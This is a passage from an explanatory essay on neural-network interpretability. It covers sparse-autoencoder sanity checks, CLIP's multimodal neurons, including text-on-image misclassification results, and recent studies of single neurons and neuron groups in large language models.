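An item can be readable without reflecting anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A second language model wrote a description of each item and used it to judge which words in a text activated the item. In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The scores fell to near chance when random noise replaced the representation of each word, so the test does not give high scores to everything.

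The explanation may be that a random network still gives the same word a similar pattern each time, and an autoencoder can learn to detect that pattern. Heap and colleagues found that items from random networks mostly responded to one word or a few. In trained networks, items in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as more abstract features would be expected to. An untrained image network would probably also preserve simple properties such as colour, so an item for green pictures would be weaker evidence of learning than an item for dogs seen from any angle.

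*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reverses the test by applying untrained autoencoders to a trained network. In two of the four CLIP layers examined, some items from trained autoencoders showed clearer concepts than random items did. In the other two, many trained items were ambiguous, and the paper concludes that the difference "is not always sharp". In a language model, an autoencoder with a frozen dictionary accounted for 43% of the variation, compared with 85% for a fully trained one. Yet its best single item for a given concept was right 67% of the time, close to the trained dictionary's 72%. Finding an item that matches a concept is therefore weak evidence that the network organises its activity around that concept.

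### Splitting a unit by its inputs

*PURE* (2024) separates a polysemantic unit's responses by circuit, meaning the earlier units that drove it in each case. It does this without building a dictionary for the layer. An earlier method looked for directions using the activations of a whole layer, but these depend on everything in the picture. The inputs that drive one unit are more specific to that unit's role. Such a method could test whether different earlier units drive unit 4e:55's responses to cats and to cars.

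The parts can help a researcher, but they don't give the network two separate units. Later layers receive only the unit's output, and an output of 8 could come from a cat or a car. To tell the two apart, a later layer has to combine that output with the outputs of other units.

### Does a dictionary item count as a grandmother cell?

A dictionary item that was active for every dog and for nothing else would be like a grandmother cell, in that it would be a single number with one meaning. One argument for ignoring the difference between the two is that a unit in the next layer can respond to a direction spread over fifty units as easily as to a single unit.

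But the item exists in a second network that researchers added, and in the original network it corresponds to a pattern over many units, not to a single unit. If such patterns counted as grandmother cells, almost any category that a weighted sum can pick out would have one, and the claim would no longer contrast with distributed codes. The number of grandmother cells would also depend on the size of the dictionary the researchers chose, whereas Barlow and Konorski were arguing about cells that exist whether or not anyone analyses them.

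The item would still be an important discovery, because it would show that the layer distinguishes dogs from everything else. It would not show whether the layer uses a localist, sparse or distributed code, since a weighted sum can decode all three.

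## Do units in models that handle language stand for particular people and things?

Most of the image networks described so far learned to choose one label for each photograph. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, instead combines a network for pictures with a network for text, and the two were trained to give similar outputs for a picture and its own caption. Captions often name people, characters and places, so a unit that distinguishes between individuals is more useful in CLIP than in an ImageNet classifier.

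Gabriel Goh and colleagues studied the picture network in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). One unit in the network's last convolutional layer responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, pictures of the word "spider" and images of real spiders. The researchers compare it with a person unit in InceptionV1, which responds to photographed faces but hardly at all to drawn faces or text.

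Goh and colleagues checked 50 units from this layer and judged 76% of them interpretable. Another 18% responded to several seemingly unrelated things, each of which made sense on its own, and they could not yet interpret the remaining 6%. Some of the mixed units responded to things that seemed to be linked. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which begin with the same letters. The unit may have learned to respond to the letters first and then to what the words refer to. Cammarata says his idea of recursive generalization came from units like this.

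CLIP also has a unit for dogs in general. Goh and colleagues built a simple ImageNet classifier that used an average of three CLIP units per class. It counted the dog unit as evidence for huskies, papillons and border collies. The correct label was among the classifier's five best guesses for 56.4% of pictures. A general dog unit is less surprising in CLIP than in InceptionV1, because CLIP's training captions often call a dog a "dog", whereas ImageNet has no general dog class.

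### How selective is a unit for one person?

Donald Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found a unit in every CLIP model they examined. To measure what activates this unit in one model, they divided its range of activations into equal intervals and searched a large collection for pictures whose activations fell in each interval. Someone then sorted about 650 of these pictures into categories without seeing the activations. Of the pictures that activated the unit by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% were related to Trump.

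The unit also responded, more weakly, to his associates Mike Pence and Steve Bannon and to "Make America Great Again" hats. Rap musicians, the video game Fortnite, rainbow flags and Martin Luther King made the unit's input to the ReLU negative.

The 90% figure is a precision at a very high threshold, and it doesn't show how many pictures of Trump the unit misses. Most pictures in the collection produce an activation near zero, so a few missed pictures of Trump would be hard to notice among them. Goh and colleagues therefore ran a second test with photographs of 11 public figures speaking at a microphone. The photographs of Trump activated the unit most. But Goh and colleagues had removed every photograph without a clear view of the face, so the unit's hit rate for ordinary pictures of him remains unknown.

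The activation threshold can also change what a unit seems to stand for. In one unit that responds to part of Africa, flags, country names and other national symbols produced the strongest activations. Pictures of people of African descent produced most of the medium activations, which are much more common. Someone who looked only at the top pictures would call the unit a country detector and miss what usually activates it.

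CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with a combination of units, not a unit for each person. The Trump unit, for example, helps represent Pence. According to OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary of the work, CLIP can also often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, and sometimes which neighbourhood. The researchers could not find a San Francisco unit, nor could they explain the recognition as a simple sum of units such as "California" and "city".

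### Objects with the wrong name written on them

A unit that responds to both a thing and its name can cause mistakes when an image shows one thing and contains the name of another. Goh and colleagues wrote a word eight times across each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often a classifier built on CLIP's units chose the class the word suggested. Without the words, it classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly.

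| Text on the photograph | Class it suggests | Photographs assigned to that class |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The text changed only 7 to 8% of the pixels. The researchers had found some of these words by looking for units sensitive to text. One unit, for instance, responds to piggy banks, dollar signs and the word "cheap". The classifier's errors are good evidence that it uses such units, though the test didn't measure what each unit contributed to its answers.

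A grandmother cell that stands for the idea of a person should respond to the person's written name, but one that stands for the person being in view should not. CLIP's units fit the first description better, so a network that has to identify what is in front of the camera needs something besides these units to tell a shark from the word "shark".

### Compared with concept cells in people

The resemblance to the human recordings is close enough that Goh and colleagues put their Spider-Man unit beside the cell that responded to Halle Berry. They didn't find a unit for Jennifer Aniston, but they did find one for *Friends* that responds to her. The main points of comparison are these:

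| | Concept cells in people | Units in CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Forms that evoke a response | photographs, drawings, written and spoken names | photographs, drawings, pictures of words |
| Selectivity for the name | some respond to one name and no other name tested | the Spider-Man unit responds to "spider" and other words |
| Related subjects | the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow | the Trump unit responds weakly to Mike Pence |
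| Which subjects have one | easiest to find for people the patient cares about | more likely for people who are common in the training pictures or provoke strong reactions |
| Likely role | linking a recognised person to memories | recognising what a picture shows |

The most important difference between concept cells and CLIP's units is their role. Patients who lose the parts of the brain that contain concept cells can generally still perceive pictures, whereas CLIP's output depends directly on the layer that contains these units. Researchers can also test a single CLIP unit on millions of pictures, which nobody could do with a cell in the epilepsy wards. The Trump unit's many weaker responses suggest that concept cells might have turned out to be just as broad in such a test.

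Goh and colleagues avoid both "grandmother neuron" and "concept neuron" as names for their units. They compare a person unit to a landscape of associations, with "the person themself as simply the tallest peak".

### Neurons in a language model

Language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each layer of a transformer adds to a running total of numbers for the current token, and part of what it adds comes from a block of hidden units, which this literature calls neurons. In many recent models, a neuron computes

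a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

and adds a · w to the running total. Here x is the input for the current token, and g, u and w are lists of weights that stay fixed after training. SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to z when z is large and close to zero when z is very negative. The first factor therefore works as a gate.

Suppose g · x is 4, so the gate is open with a value of about 3.9. If u · x is 3, the neuron's activation is about 11.8. If u · x is −3, the activation is about −11.8, and the neuron pushes the running total in the opposite direction. A ReLU unit can't do this, because its output is never negative. A neuron like this one can therefore do one job when its activation is positive and another when it is negative.

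Early attempts to interpret such neurons had little success. In 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* scored the neurons of a small one-layer model out of 14. The median score was 0, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron. The same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started reported that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Also in 2023, Wes Gurnee and colleagues found features represented by small groups of neurons, using sparse probes, which are classifiers limited to a few neurons. Shone and Dunlap cite that work as one reason researchers stopped studying single neurons.

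### One main job per side

Cammarata now gives a very different estimate. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, he and his colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire judged that about 90% of neuron sides have one main function. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and the team does not yet understand 2–4%.

The models, the tools and the definition of success all changed between the 1.7% and 90% figures, so we can't read the difference as a rise. Cammarata himself says that the new figure also depends on how many weak activations one counts. For example, one neuron in a language model responds strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. With the weaker activations included, it is closer to a neuron for the age of steamships than to a *Titanic* neuron. When Cammarata considered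 only strong activations, in small samples, about 97% of the mixtures no longer looked arbitrary.

Whether a neuron appears to have a single job also depends on how it is judged. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs until the researchers noticed that it was often active just before the word "boat". Their tool had missed this because it analysed only the preceding text. This is a real discovery about the neuron, but it also shows that the judgement depends heavily on how willing someone is to keep looking for a link. Cammarata regards the overall percentage as a rough guide and says he added it because early readers felt lost without one.

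Even if the estimate is right, a neuron with one job on each side may have two jobs in total. A neuron with one main job can also respond more weakly to many related things, which a grandmother cell wouldn't do.

### Removing weak activations and predicting strong ones

In the companion paper, Tigges and colleagues replace judgement with measurement as far as possible. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For every token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%.

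If the loss was 2, for example, it would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct token, e to the power of minus the loss, would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. But an average can hide a large effect on rare tokens, as it hid the effect of removing the bed and waterfall units from scene classifiers. The average loss would also rise by 0.058 if one token in 50 became 18 times less likely and the other 49 were unchanged. Names of particular people and things are often rare, so weak activations might still matter for them.

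Next, Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's strong activations by circuit, meaning the earlier neurons that drove it and the later ones that used its output. They call each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One exception is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. The link could be spelling, since "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado", or weather, since Colorado gets tornadoes. Testing the neuron on texts about avocados, which share only the spelling, and hailstorms, which share only the weather, would help to decide between them.

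Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
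- **Writing.** From the descriptions, the agents wrote texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text makes the detection test easy, because very little of it is related to Colorado. Suppose one passage in 1,000 of ordinary text strongly activates a neuron, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of the passages that do and 95% of those that don't. The judge would wrongly mark about 50 passages for each one it correctly found. Passages about Utah or Denver Airport would be a harder test of whether the description is exact. The simulation result is more impressive, because it requires the description to capture how strongly the neuron fires on each token and also tests the effect on the model.

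A readable neuron is also interesting only if arbitrary mixtures of neurons are less readable, so Tigges and colleagues include these mixtures, called random directions, as baselines. Goh and colleagues had the impression that CLIP's units were easier to interpret than random directions, which is consistent with the rotation tests on image networks.

### What others have checked

Cammarata, Tigges and their co-authors all work at Goodfire, so independent checks are especially important. The best support for their general approach came from outside Goodfire, before the essay. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computations as sparse autoencoders do.

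The group that publishes as inneratom-ai tested the sparsity result on 23 open models. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than the number of neurons, and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000, while the largest needed 21.5%, or about 286,000.

They also found that the published figure for Goodfire's model leaves out a shared expert, which processes every token and was left untouched by Tigges and colleagues. When the shared expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. If all the active neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough. Activity is still sparse by this measure, but less so than the published figure indicates.

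The group also found that neurons in two mixture-of-experts models looked unusually selective because the router had already sorted the tokens. When the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering program, the neurons looked almost as selective. A neuron in an expert that receives mostly place names can look like a place detector because it receives few other tokens. The group hasn't tested this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. They plan a labelling study of the 90% estimate, which nobody outside Goodfire has tested yet.

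*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) seems to contradict that estimate. It reports that even the neurons most strongly tied to one concept consistently respond to several, though different concepts tend to activate a neuron at different strengths, with little overlap. Both findings could hold if a neuron's strongest responses are usually to one concept and its weaker responses are to others, as with the *Titanic* neuron. The disagreement would then be mainly about whether to count the weaker responses.

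In a reply to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters points out that it is also unknown whether the same methods would work on the leading AI companies' private models, although at least some of the methods probably would.

### What a neuron adds to the answer

Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, study what a neuron contributes instead of what activates it. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same list of numbers, so its contributions vary much less than its inputs. They read these lists with the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the J-lens averages Jacobians over many positions in text. Jacobians record how small changes at one point in a model affect later points. The average translates a pattern inside the model into the concepts it represents.

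In at most about 1% of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. The lens might sometimes miss a weak second concept, because noisy positions can distort the average. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

Their example of the neuron that adds "John", both for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, shows why the two approaches give different answers. An automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John. Judged by its inputs, the neuron looks like a mixture of computer security and the Bible, even though it has one clear effect on the output.

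But this neuron promotes a word. A grandmother cell for the evangelist would not respond to a question about password cracking. The human cell for Halle Berry linked different pictures and a name to one person, whereas this neuron links one name to two different things. A neuron can therefore be easy to interpret without standing for a particular person.

Readable neurons can still serve as rough detectors. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

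### One meaning, many neurons

A neuron may have one readable meaning even though many other neurons help to represent the same thing. For example, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact.

Suppose a model has to say where the Eiffel Tower is. A neuron for France adds 2 to the score for "Paris", one for the French language adds 1 and one for famous landmarks adds 3. "Rome" has a score of 2.5, so the model answers "Paris", which scores 6. It still answers "Paris" if any one of the three neurons is missing, because the score is then at least 3. If the France and landmark neurons are both missing, the score drops to 1 and the model answers "Rome". Each neuron is easy to understand, but none stands for the Eiffel Tower.

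Similarly, CLIP represents many emotions by combining units, since it has fewer emotion units than English has words for emotions. "Bored" is roughly a relaxed unit plus a grumpy unit, and "surprised" is a celebration unit plus a shock unit.

Several neurons can also do the same job. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly influence predictions together. They recorded the most influential neurons for ten million pieces of text, linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance, and split the resulting network into groups. They then tested the groups on new text. Most of these researchers also work at Goodfire.

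One group consists of six neurons in six different layers. After the word "an", these neurons promote words that begin with a vowel. To test a group, the researchers compared the model's predictions before and after removing it, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the original probability of token i and qᵢ is its new one. If the model was certain of a word and its probability falls to a half, D is about 0.7, which was the threshold for calling a group necessary.

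| Change to the six layers | Median D |
|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Remove nearly all neurons | 3.15 |
| Keep only the six and four others that are among the most influential for over 20% of all texts | 0.053 |

Ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers therefore account for almost all of the layers' effect in this situation. Yet removing any one of the six does almost no damage. The neurons seem to promote the same outcome, and those that remain are enough to produce it.

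Several identical neurons can form a localist code, like the thousands of mother cells in Lettvin's story. If the six neurons did nothing else, they would be a small set of dedicated units for a rule of grammar, even if removing one caused no detectable damage. The neurons in the Eiffel Tower example have different meanings and would help with many other facts, so together they form a sparse or distributed code. Removing one neuron at a time would give the same result in both cases, so an experimenter has to look at what each neuron does elsewhere to tell them apart.

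The groups of neurons that Shilov and colleagues describe mostly handle grammar, common phrases, formatting and arithmetic, not people or objects. One group of seven neurons copies a name from earlier in the text, such as a file called Delta.exe, but it works for any name. Using groups of up to 128 neurons, the researchers could explain what at least one layer contributed for 10.3% of new texts, and what at least 12 layers contributed for 3.3%. The rest may depend on larger sets of neurons, or on small groups that the search missed.
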